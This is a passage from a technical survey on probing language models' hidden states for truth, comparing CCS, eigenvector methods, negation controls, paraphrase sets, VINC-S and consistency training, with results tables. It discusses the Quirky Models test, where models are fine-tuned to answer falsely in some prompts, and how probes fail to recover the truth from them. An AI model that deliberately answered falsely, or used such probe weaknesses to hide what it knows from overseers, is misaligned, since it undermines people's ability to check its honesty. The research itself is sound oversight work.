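Using that knowledge can make a concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to detect, according to EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, which describes a version of the method that uses each text's label. For example, suppose the "Yes" texts score 0 or 2 along some direction, equally often, and the "No" texts score 0, 2 or 4. A score of 0 or 2 could come from either group. Subtracting the group means, 1 and 2, turns the scores into −1 and 1 for "Yes" and −2, 0 and 2 for "No", so every odd score now belongs to a "Yes" text and every even score to a "No" text. A probe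 with a hidden layer can use this difference, but a linear probe can't. This effect may have contributed to the failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's nonlinear CCS probes, which learned to detect "not" in normalised hidden states.

Erasing the ending also leaves its combinations with other features in place. If half the prompts contain a positive opinion from Alice and half a negative one, e·f·v averages to zero among both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so it can't be used to tell which group a text belongs to. To remove it, a researcher would have to specify the combination "ending agrees with Alice" and erase that too. If Alice were usually right, this would also remove much of the truth signal.

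There is little evidence that erasure helps in practice. EleutherAI's project combined erasure with several other changes, and the group judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful because no method generalised predictably better than the others.

### Solving for the direction directly

Training CCS from different random starting points can give different probes. Schouten and Bloem replace the training with a calculation that always gives the same result. They argue that a probe should have relative consistency, meaning that its two scores for a pair cancel by more than one would expect from their size, and not only because both are close to zero.

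Let X₊ be a table with the normalised hidden state of one "Yes" text in each row, and let X₋ be the table for the "No" texts. For a direction w of length one, the members of a pair have the scores A and B, as before. The method forms the matrix

M = −(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)

and solves Mw = λw. The solutions w are the matrix's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue λ equal to −2 times the sum of AB over all pairs. A large positive λ means that the scores in a pair tend to have opposite signs, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue becomes the probe.

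This is the covariance-only method that rescued the probes on the full stop. It still has some preference for spread. A direction with variance 1 and exactly opposite scores gets 2 per pair, while one with variance 3 and a correlation of only −0.5 gets 3. A second version avoids this by dividing instead of subtracting:

sum of (A − B)² / (sum of A² + sum of B²)

The ratio is 2 for exact opposites, 1 for unrelated scores and 0 for identical ones, whatever their size. By the same token, it can favour a direction that hardly varies at all. On data sets where CCS is reliable, both versions match it almost exactly. They are more informative where CCS depends on its starting point (accuracies on Llama-2-7b, with 30 runs of CCS):

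| Data set and token | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | Subtracting | Dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, answer | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48% | 93% | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| COPA, answer | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| RTE, answer | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 50% |

The calculation removes the risk of an unlucky run, but a typical run of CCS does slightly better on the first two data sets. On COPA and RTE, both approaches score close to chance.

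The full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, helps explain these failures. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues for SNLI are more evenly spread. For COPA, a test of causal reasoning in which the model chooses the more likely of two causes or effects, two eigenvalues stand out.

Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores to find out what the first COPA direction represented. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best run of CCS. The model therefore represented the right answer to some extent, but the two options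 in a pair often also differed in mood, which was more prominent.

Anyone building pairs can read extreme examples without labels, but choosing the second eigenvector because it has the higher accuracy requires labels. A spectrum with one dominant eigenvalue also does not prove that the feature is truth. If the true answer is always the more plausible one, truth and plausibility may appear as a single direction.

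The method also extends to more than two texts. Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and formed all six possible pairs. The first eigenvector separated statements by whether they were true, the second by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third by whether they contained "not". The first two correspond to the general and polarity-sensitive directions that Bürger and colleagues had found using labels.

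### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

Other methods leave the probe unchanged and test whether it responds to the intended feature. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* replaces "not" with the string "ttt", so that "Men should not show vulnerability" becomes "Men should ttt show vulnerability". This removes the negation but keeps the sentence's length and its other words. If a probe scores as well with "ttt" as with "not", its score does not depend on negation.

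Each item pairs a safe statement with a harmful one. Write s₊ and s₋ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for its outputs on the harmful statement. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊. The first score, Polar-Consistency, measures departures from this:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋)

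The signs make the score negative when the probe favours the safe statement under one ending and the harmful statement under the other. The ideal is a value close to zero. The second score, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

The first two rows below come from the paper, and the others follow from the formulas:

| Behaviour of the probe | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | PC | CI |
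|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement, rejects the harmful one | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detects only "Yes" and "No" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combines "not" with the ending (harmful statement negated) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

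Polar-Consistency alone can't distinguish a good probe from a useless one, since both can score zero. The Contradiction Index identifies a probe that has learned only the endings. But a probe that detects the word "not" and combines it with the ending gets perfect values on both scores, so only its accuracy reveals the problem. In the set of negated pairs, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the rule "not means harmful" would be right about 53% of the time. The researchers also advise using the two scores together with accuracy.

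They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In those with at least 2 billion, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed Polar-Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between the negated pairs and a set that also contained freely rephrased pairs changed these measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. The loss of "not" therefore affected the probes on these models much more than the style of the pairs did. Instruction-trained models generally had higher accuracy and a lower Contradiction Index than their base versions.

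These comparisons cover only layers where accuracy reached 62.5%, about half the layers in the larger models and a fifth in the smaller ones. Even among layers of the larger models with at least 75% accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would score if it output 0.5 for everything.

One of the smaller models, a version of DeBERTa-large trained to detect hate speech, separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, but its two scores barely changed with most replacements for "not". By the logic of the control, this suggests that the probe relied mostly on something other than negation, perhaps the vocabulary of hate speech. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* instead describes the result as stability.

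The researchers also tried "eps", "moo", "urm", "432" and a row of slashes as markers. In models that had separated the statements well, every marker lowered accuracy. In GPT-2, which had separated them poorly, the scores varied from one marker to another. A researcher using this control should therefore first check that the probe works, then try several markers.

A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than no drop. A nonsense word may disrupt the whole sentence, and many of the pairs were not strict negations. For example, "Single mothers are not responsible parents" is paired with "Single mothers raise their children responsibly". Replacing "not" with "ttt" makes both sentences sound favourable, so a probe that detects only tone would also lose accuracy. A real word such as "indeed", which Zhou and colleagues used to balance their prompts, would avoid the disruption. In strict negation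 pairs, both sentences would then make the same claim, and any probe that still distinguished them would be detecting an artifact.

### Premises before a claim

A probe for truth should also respond sensibly to evidence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's output for the hypothesis changed. In one example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". The hypothesis is labelled "correct" in one text of the contrast pair and "incorrect" in the other.

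They called the premise correct, called it incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated premise, or replaced its letters with random characters, and compared the probe's output in each case with its output for the hypothesis alone. The premise effect is the change caused by a premise called correct, and they expressed the probe's errors as multiples of it. If an unrelated premise moves the output half as far as a premise called correct does, the error is 0.5.

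The following results are for Llama-2-7b and supervised probes that logistic regression fitted to the differences within pairs. The second to fourth columns give the average output for hypotheses that follow from the premise:

| Data set, probe trained with or without premises | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
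| EntailmentBank, without | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank, with | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI, without | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, with | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Relevant premises shifted the probes' outputs in the right direction, even when the probes had been trained without premises. But irrelevant premises shifted the outputs too, and for probes trained without premises, a string of random characters had about as large an effect as the real premise. Training with premises roughly halved this error. These probes were between 84% and 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

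How a probe should respond when the text calls a premise incorrect depends on the premise. EntailmentBank uses facts from school science, such as New York's location in the northern hemisphere, so a model might reasonably trust its own knowledge over the text. SNLI describes pictures that the model can't see, so it has only the text to rely on. The probes did roughly the reverse. On EntailmentBank, calling the premise incorrect cancelled most of its effect. On SNLI, it made little difference to the probe trained with premises, and the other probe scored the hypothesis slightly higher than when the premise was called correct. Ordinary usage may partly explain the SNLI result, because rejecting "Four children are playing in some water" as a description still suggests that the picture shows something similar.

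Schouten and colleagues also shifted the hidden states of premises in Llama-2-13b away from "true" along a probe's direction. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of those the premises contradicted rose. The model therefore appears to use these directions to some extent when it draws inferences, even though the probes' outputs are not fully coherent.

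This control detects probes that ignore context or react to any text placed before the claim. It can't show whether the probe or the model is at fault, since even a perfect probe will give incoherent answers if the model itself is incoherent.

### Cheap baselines

Three further controls take little time and apply to any set of pairs. The simplest is a random probe. Choosing the better of two signs after the fact raises the expected accuracy of pure guessing on n test questions to about 50% plus 40/√n percentage points, which is 54% for 100 questions. Random directions do much better, averaging 63.9% in Fry and colleagues' tests, because each one picks up a little of every strong feature in the hidden states, including truth. Researchers therefore need to measure the random baseline on the same hidden states as the real probe, with the same normalisation and the same choice of sign. If they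 picked the best of 32 layers for the real probe, they should do the same for the random ones. The 60% to 70% that Schouten and Bloem obtained from the consistency term alone looks much less impressive beside such a baseline, though their models and data differ from those of Fry and colleagues.

A random probe shows whether the method has found anything, but not whether it has found truth. A classifier that sees only part of the text can help determine that. One of Schouten and colleagues' unsupervised probes reached 63% on SNLI, although its output hardly depended on the premise. Without the premise, the hypothesis has no correct label. They attribute the result to the clues in SNLI's hypotheses described earlier, which a simple text classifier would have exposed before anyone trained a probe.

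For pairs that end in "Yes" and "No", the ending alone doesn't indicate which answer is correct, so the classifier should predict the correct ending from the question's word counts or length. This test detects clues in vocabulary and style but misses improbable word combinations, such as Baghdad with China. The model's own log-probability for each text is a better baseline for those.

The last control is to train a probe on one construction and test it on another, for example from negation pairs to answer-swap pairs, or from affirmative sentences to negated ones. This catches features tied to a single template, and it revealed the inverted probes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It misses anything the two constructions share, such as plausibility in the affirmative sentences about cities and Spanish words. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the truth direction itself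 can change with the template, as it did when Poulis and colleagues placed statements inside a question.

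## Whether paraphrase sets give cleaner contrasts

A paraphrase set is a group of sentences that make the same claim in different words, such as "Oslo is in Norway", "Norway is where Oslo is" and "Oslo is a Norwegian city", so they are either all true or all false. A truth direction should give all three sentences about the same score, whereas a direction that depends on word order or length would not. Adding paraphrases to contrast pairs might remove some of the template artifacts that the pairs alone do not remove.

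EleutherAI built this idea into a probing method in the same project that used erasure. The group compared paraphrases to the altered copies of photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. A reworded claim keeps its truth value, just as a cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

### Why agreement still needs opposites

Requiring paraphrases to agree also has a trivial solution. If the hidden states don't vary along some direction, every text gets the same score, so all paraphrases agree perfectly. A method must therefore reward both agreement between paraphrases and differences in score between different claims.

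Even then, the method can find the topic instead of truth. A direction for "about Norway" gives the three sentences above the same score and sentences about Peru a different one. "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway" have the same topic but different truth values, so contrast pairs like this one rule out that direction. Paraphrases can therefore supplement contrast pairs but not replace them.

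### What averaging removes

The simplest use of a paraphrase set is to average the scores of its members. Suppose that paraphrase j of a claim has the score

τa + g + εⱼ

Here τ is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and a is the strength of the truth signal. The number g stands for everything else that the paraphrases share, and εⱼ is the effect of one particular wording, with variance V. The average over k paraphrases is

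τa + g + (ε₁ + … + εₖ)/k

If the wording effects are independent, the variance of the last term is V/k. If each two of them have a correlation of ρ, it is V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which never falls below ρV. Paraphrases by one language model in one style could well have correlated effects. The table shows how much of the variance from wording remains:

| Number of paraphrases | Independent effects | Correlation of 0.3 |
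|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 9 | 11% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% |

For example, suppose a = V = 1, g = 0, and the wording effects follow a normal distribution. A single wording then gives the right classification 84% of the time. Nine independent wordings raise this to 99.9%, and nine correlated ones to 95%.

Averaging over paraphrases does not change g, the component they all share, however many paraphrases there are. If every wording of a negated claim contains "not", the effect of "not" is part of g. So are the effects of the names in the claim and of any opinion that appears in every prompt.

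Averaging over paraphrases also helps less when contrast pairs are carefully matched, because taking the difference and normalising each wording separately already remove all of the wording effect except the part that varies from claim to claim.

### VINC-S, term by term

EleutherAI's method is called VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It starts with clusters, each containing k paraphrases of a claim and k paraphrases of its negation. For each cluster, it computes two centroids, which are the average hidden state of the claim's paraphrases and the average hidden state of the negation's. It then looks for a direction w of length one that maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

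- The variance term is the variance of the claims' centroids along w plus that of the negations' centroids. It rewards directions along which different claims get different scores.
- The invariance term is minus the average variance among paraphrases within a cluster, computed separately for claims and negations and then added. It is zero when all the paraphrases agree, and negative otherwise.
- The negative-covariance term is −2 times the covariance between the centroids of claims and those of their negations. It rewards opposite scores within a pair.
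- The supervision term requires some labels. It is the variance between the average hidden state of true statements and that of false ones.

Each term has the form wᵀAw, where A is a matrix computed from the hidden states, so their weighted sum does too. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector of the combined matrix with the most positive eigenvalue, as in Schouten and Bloem's method. The eigenvalue furthest from zero may be negative, because the invariance term can only lower the sum.

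Two older methods are special cases. Weighting variance and negative covariance equally and dropping the other terms gives CRC-TPC. Using supervision alone gives the difference between the averages of true and false statements.

An invented example shows how the unsupervised terms interact when each has a weight of 1. Suppose that four features lie along perpendicular directions, and that wording effects average out within each cluster:

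| Feature | Scores | Variance | Invariance | Negative covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 or −1, opposite within a pair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic | 2 or −2, equal within a pair | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Wording | 3 or −3, varying within a cluster | 0 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Answer matches Alice's opinion | 1.5 or −1.5, opposite within a pair | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

If only the first three features exist, VINC-S finds truth, though without the negative-covariance term it would find the topic. The invariance term doesn't change which feature it finds, because taking centroids has already removed the variance from wording. With few paraphrases per cluster, averaging removes less of that variance, so the term matters more. If the fourth feature is present, VINC-S finds it instead of truth, because every paraphrase of a claim comes with the same opinion from Alice.

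### The Quirky Models test

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models trained to answer some prompts wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

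Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, using the size of the smaller number for addition. In the main test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need the truth about harder ones, which the model may answer falsely.

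With equivalent wordings inside a standard frame, EleutherAI obtained these AUROCs, averaged over all layers:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings (variance without negative covariance) | 0.648 |
| Difference of averages | 0.630 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

The best and worst scores differ by less than 0.04. The negative-covariance term lowered the scores, and all the settings that included variance but not negative covariance tied for the best score, regardless of how they weighted invariance and supervision. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that invariance itself helped, and EleutherAI says only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

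The harm from the negative-covariance term is hard to reconcile with the theory, since that term excludes the topic in the example above. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning a model on one narrow set of questions makes the correct answer the largest source of variation, so there is no stronger topic to exclude. The probes also read the hidden state of an answer added to the prompt, whereas fine-tuning had trained the models to respond at the end of the prompt. EleutherAI names this mismatch as a limitation.

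The test was also a poor measure of the value of paraphrases. EleutherAI erased linear information about which wording a text used and computed centroids, so most of the wording effects were probably gone before the invariance term applied. It also averaged every method's final scores over the paraphrases, so the baselines' scores include any benefit from that averaging.

### Template noise

When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all their wordings of a task together, its accuracy varied less between wordings than that of calibrated zero-shot prompting (a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points compared with 6.1). But they used the wordings as additional training data, and the CCS loss has no term that rewards agreement between different wordings of a question.

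In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues compared using several templates with using one and found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse on yes-no questions for two of their three models, and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla and on topic classification for T5. It made the film review results vary less between training runs, so they used one template in their main experiments.

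Varied templates can even do serious harm. Mallen and colleagues compared three setups on Mistral 7B. The first used one template throughout. The second gave each question one of at least ten templates at random. The third did the same but put each text into a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" The results show how far each probe closed the gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers (0%) and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts (100%):

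| Method | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Difference of averages on pairs | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CRC-TPC | 59% | 6% | 64% |

Mixing the templates lowered the AUROC of CCS from about 0.82 to 0.56. Logistic regression performed almost as well as before, so the hidden states still contained the answer. The template had evidently become a competing feature that varies from pair to pair, like the added "Banana" and "Shed".

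Each question appeared in only one wording, so these were not paraphrase sets, and the effects of wording could not average out. Putting every question in all ten templates would balance the wordings. A researcher could also then subtract each wording's mean, computed over the same questions, so that differences between the means could not come from differences between questions.

The standard frame undid most of the damage to CCS and all of the damage to CRC-TPC, and a result from Poulis and colleagues suggests why. Placing statements inside a question changed the truth direction, but rewording the instructions barely changed it, so the frame around a claim seems to matter more than its exact words. Paraphrase sets therefore probably reduce template noise somewhat, but researchers can get much of the benefit by ending every text the same way.

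### How truth directions hold up under rewording

Paraphrase invariance can help only if one direction separates true from false statements in every wording. The model might instead represent truth along different directions in different wordings, and a probe trained on one wording would then fail on another. Unfamiliar wording might also weaken the truth signal itself, so that even a probe trained on that wording would do poorly.

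Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether changing the form of a statement weakens the signal. They altered statements from four data sets by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("In Norway, Oslo is"), or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, for ten models from four families. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on simple true-false statements was at least 0.96 before the changes. It fell as the text became less probable under the model, and it also fell on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

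The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and close to zero for Gemma 3 4B. Translation caused a larger decline than the surprisingness of the text would predict. This seems to conflict with Bürger and colleagues' finding that German statements fit the same two directions as English ones. But Bürger and colleagues checked their German sentences, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation, so mistranslations could explain part of the Haller result.

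Haller and colleagues used typos and scrambled word order to make the text unfamiliar, changes that a paraphrase set would not normally include. They acknowledge that natural rewordings would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically. Their results show that odd paraphrases can weaken the signal, which is a reason to keep the wordings ordinary.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a test that kept an "honesty direction" fixed and changed the wording of the questions. The direction came from TruthfulQA questions in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 reworded questions in all five models, barely above chance.

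Wording may not fully explain this large fall. A direction tied to wording should fail more badly as the wording changes more. Replacing individual words changes a sentence much less than restructuring it or translating it into another language and back, yet the scores for the three kinds of rewording were almost identical (0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 for Llama 3.1 8B). The reworded questions also came from a held-out set, so the direction may have failed partly because the questions were new. And a direction found after fine-tuning on wrong answers need not be the one that an ordinary model uses for truth.

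*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much more favourable results from an experiment on Qwen2-7B. The experiment used 817 TruthfulQA questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer had five versions: the original and four that added an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". In the part of the hidden state that best separated correct from incorrect answers, the variance between the two was 4,223.64, and the variance among versions of the same answer was 242.80, or 5.4% of the total. A probe trained on the original answers lost 7.2% when tested on the altered versions with new questions.

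However, adding an opening phrase doesn't change the answer, and every version ends with the same words. The researchers had also used labels to select the part of the hidden state where correctness stood out, which partly explains the high ratio. Truth directions evidently persist after small additions, at least in this model, but the evidence is too weak to tell how well they persist after thorough rewording.

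### Paraphrases that change the truth value

A paraphrase set also fails if some of its members are not true paraphrases. Suppose that a fraction q of the paraphrases have the opposite truth value by mistake. Along the truth direction, the average score of a large set then shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2q, and the variance within the set rises from zero to

1 − (1 − 2q)² = 4q(1 − q)

At an error rate of 5%, wording appears to account for 19% of the variance that comes from truth, so the invariance term penalises the truth direction. In the invented example, the total for truth falls from 4 to 2.86, while a rival feature that the faulty rewording doesn't change keeps its full value.

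Faulty paraphrases affect true and false claims differently. Suppose a museum opens at ten. "The museum opens at nine" is false, but a paraphrase that drops the exact time, "The museum opens in the morning", is true. Dropping a detail can make a false claim true, but it can't make a true claim false. Adding a detail can instead make a true claim false. A language model might also correct a false claim while rewriting it. If these errors occur mostly among false claims, they weaken the truth signal more for those claims than for true ones.

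Strict instructions can limit the errors. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt requesting questions with the "same truth conditions" and answers that add no new facts and keep the key name unchanged. Such instructions don't guarantee equivalence, so a sample still needs checking by hand, with true and false claims checked separately. For contrast pairs, it is also safer to reword the claim first and then negate each version, because a claim and its negation may no longer contradict each other if they are reworded separately.

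### Polarity

Averaging over ordinary paraphrases does not remove the effect of polarity. If all wordings of a claim are affirmative and all wordings of its negation contain "not", the average keeps the full effect of "not". An answer-swap pair with affirmative wordings still gives the mixture t_G + t_P however many wordings it has, where t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one.

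The result changes if the set mixes affirmative and negated wordings with the same truth value. "Seven is odd" and "Seven is not even" say the same thing about a whole number, but only one contains "not". Under the formula of Bürger and colleagues, their hidden states are

affirmative: μ_A + τ·t_G + τ·t_P

negated: μ_N + τ·t_G − τ·t_P

After normalisation for each polarity, the difference between these two paraphrases is 2τ·t_P. Requiring them to agree penalises t_P and does not affect t_G. Averaging them has a similar effect because the t_P terms cancel. If the other member of an answer-swap pair consists of "Seven is even" and "Seven is not odd", the difference between the two averages is 2τ·t_G. Such a mixed set would thus give answer-swap pairs the main advantage of negation pairs.

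This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. It works only at layers where t_G is present, and only for claims whose predicate has an exact complement. "Odd" and "even" are complements for whole numbers, but no everyday word is the complement of "in Norway".

A paraphrase set could catch a probe whose answers flip when a number comparison is reworded. For example, "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" and "Fifty-two is smaller than sixty-one" are paraphrases built with antonyms. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only words and short word sequences. After training on "larger than" sentences and testing on "smaller than" sentences, the word classifier was wrong every time, while Marks and Tegmark's probe was right 7% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. On the smaller model, the probe was wrong nearly as often as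 the word classifier, which has no knowledge of numbers. A paraphrase set that included both forms would have penalised that probe's direction.

The same comparison also shows that the probes don't simply rely on wording elsewhere. Words alone predicted truth at close to chance on most of the data sets. After training on sentences about cities and their negations, the word classifier scored 50% on negated sentences about Spanish words, while the probes scored 96% and 99%. In sets this well balanced, wording adds noise but doesn't predict truth, so paraphrases have less to correct.

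### Rival features

Paraphrase sets help separate truth from rival features, such as plausibility or somebody's opinion, only if those features vary within the set, and usually they don't. Every wording of "Paris is in France" contains two names that often occur together, and the strict instruction to keep the key name unchanged ensures this. A direction for "Paris and France belong together" is therefore as stable across paraphrases as a direction for truth.

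A feature for Alice's beliefs is also stable across paraphrases, because if she believes that a review is positive, she believes it however the claim is worded. The same holds for a mistaken label. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and penalized the strong models when their predictions differed between a text and its paraphrase. The penalty brought no improvement on the data sets they tried, although they had not tuned the method carefully. A model that has learned its supervisor's mistakes can repeat them in every wording without being penalized.

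The Quirky Models benchmark deliberately includes a rival feature, the answer the model has learned to give. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and CRC-TPC on Alice's easy questions alone, the probes rarely switched to Bob's answers on his questions. Averaged over all models, each method closed 54% of the gap. When they trained the same methods on all the questions, including Bob's, the figures dropped to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC-TPC. The larger training set added both Bob's prompts and harder questions, so either could have caused the drop. In both cases, the drop removed the main advantage of methods without labels, which is that they can use questions nobody can check.

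A researcher who suspects a particular rival feature can vary it deliberately. If Alice agrees with the claim in half of the texts in a set and disagrees in the other half, her opinion cancels in the average and the invariance term penalises any direction that tracks it. The texts are then no longer just paraphrases, since they differ in content as well as wording. As with erasure, this only works if the researcher knows which feature to target.

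## Negated claims and altered answers in consistency training

Researchers have used contrast pairs to train language models as well as to probe them. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so at worst it finds the wrong feature, but training changes the model's answers and the hidden states behind them. The model can become consistent without becoming correct, by developing whatever feature lowers the loss most easily. A probe trained afterwards may find that same feature, so it can't serve as an independent check.

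### Three cheap minima

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a claim and q the probability that it gives to the claim's negation. The simplest consistency loss is

L = (p + q − 1)²

This loss is zero for a model that judges everything correctly, but also for three kinds of model that don't:

| Behaviour | p | q | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 to every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No verdict on anything |
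| Accepts a false claim and rejects its negation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | Both verdicts wrong |
| Calls every text with "not" false | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right only when the claim is true |

A confidence term like the one in CCS removes only the first of these solutions. Normalisation stops a linear probe from just detecting "not", but it has no equivalent for a model's answers. As described earlier, a model can detect "not" within its first few layers, so training can easily reach the third solution.

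The loss has the same slope, 2(p + q − 1), in both p and q, whether or not the claim is true. If training adjusted the two probabilities directly, they would move by equal amounts, and the text that started out more likely would stay more likely.

Training adjusts the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the same change in score moves a probability near 0.5 further than one near 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Lyon is the capital of France" and 0.3 to its negation. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so training lowers both. In a small step, each probability p moves in proportion to [p(1 − p)]². This is 0.0081 for the claim and 0.0441 for the negation, so the negation falls about five times as far. Since the negation is true, most of the correction makes the model less accurate.

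For a true claim, such as one about Paris, the same correction would have been an improvement. If we ignore how training on one pair affects others, the loss favours the more confident of two conflicting judgements, so it raises accuracy only if the more confident judgement is right more often than the other.

### Lowering the probability of an excluded word

An early attempt to train a model on negation came from Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*. They worked with BERT, a masked language model from 2018. They negated sentences from Wikipedia with grammatical rules, placed each original before its negated version, and hid a word in the second sentence. One example was "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational …". Training then lowered the probability of the excluded word with an unlikelihood loss:

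L = −log(1 − P(soul))

In other examples the second sentence repeated the first, and a second loss kept the model's predictions on these examples close to its original ones. Without the first sentence as context, the method did poorly. A sentence like "He did not advocate navigational improvements" doesn't rule out any word unless the reader knows the facts.

Hosseini and colleagues called the trained model BERTNOT and tested it on negated facts with a missing word. Training reduced how often the top prediction was the excluded word from 9.0% to 3.9% of prompts, averaged over four sources of facts. Training with the second loss alone gave 8.0%, so most of the improvement came from the unlikelihood loss. Accuracy on the affirmative versions barely changed.

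However, the test counts any word other than the excluded one as a success. For "iOS is not developed by …", the top prediction changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft", which is a sensible answer. For "Charles Nodier did not die in …", it changed from "Paris" to "vain", which is good English but requires no knowledge of where Nodier died. Accuracy on inference tests with negated sentences rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for RTE, but by less than two percentage points for SNLI and MNLI.

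Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, later examined whether this training had changed how the model represents truth. They trained probes with labels on facts such as "Germany is a member of NATO", using the average of the hidden states of all tokens, and compared BERTNOT with two models that had no special training on negation:

| Probe and training sentences | Tested on | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BERTNOT |
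|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 affirmative | Affirmative | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Linear, 1,000 affirmative | Negated | 26% | 26% | 19% |
| Linear, 7,000 of each | Affirmative | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| Linear, 7,000 of each | Negated | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| Small neural network, 7,000 of each | Affirmative | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Small neural network, 7,000 of each | Negated | 85% | 83% | 83% |

A probe trained on affirmative sentences gave inverted answers on negated ones, most strongly in BERTNOT. In the terms used earlier, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P still outweighed the general direction t_G. The neural-network probe did well on both kinds of sentence, but it can combine "not" with the truth of the bare claim itself, so its success doesn't show that the language model had combined them. Singh and colleagues conclude that changing a model's output after "not" isn't enough to teach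 it that "not" reverses the truth of a claim.

This conclusion would be firmer if they had tested plain BERT as well as RoBERTa and DeBERTa. BERTNOT is a trained version of BERT, so its training may have had an effect that can't be seen without that comparison. One of their controls suggests what BERTNOT may have learned instead. They ran a probe trained to detect "not" on sentences where "actually" replaced it. If the probe had responded only to negation, its accuracy would have dropped to about 50%, but in BERTNOT it stayed at 81%. Assuming equal numbers of affirmative and altered sentences, the probe classified roughly two thirds of the sentences with "actually" as negated.

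### Logical rules as a loss

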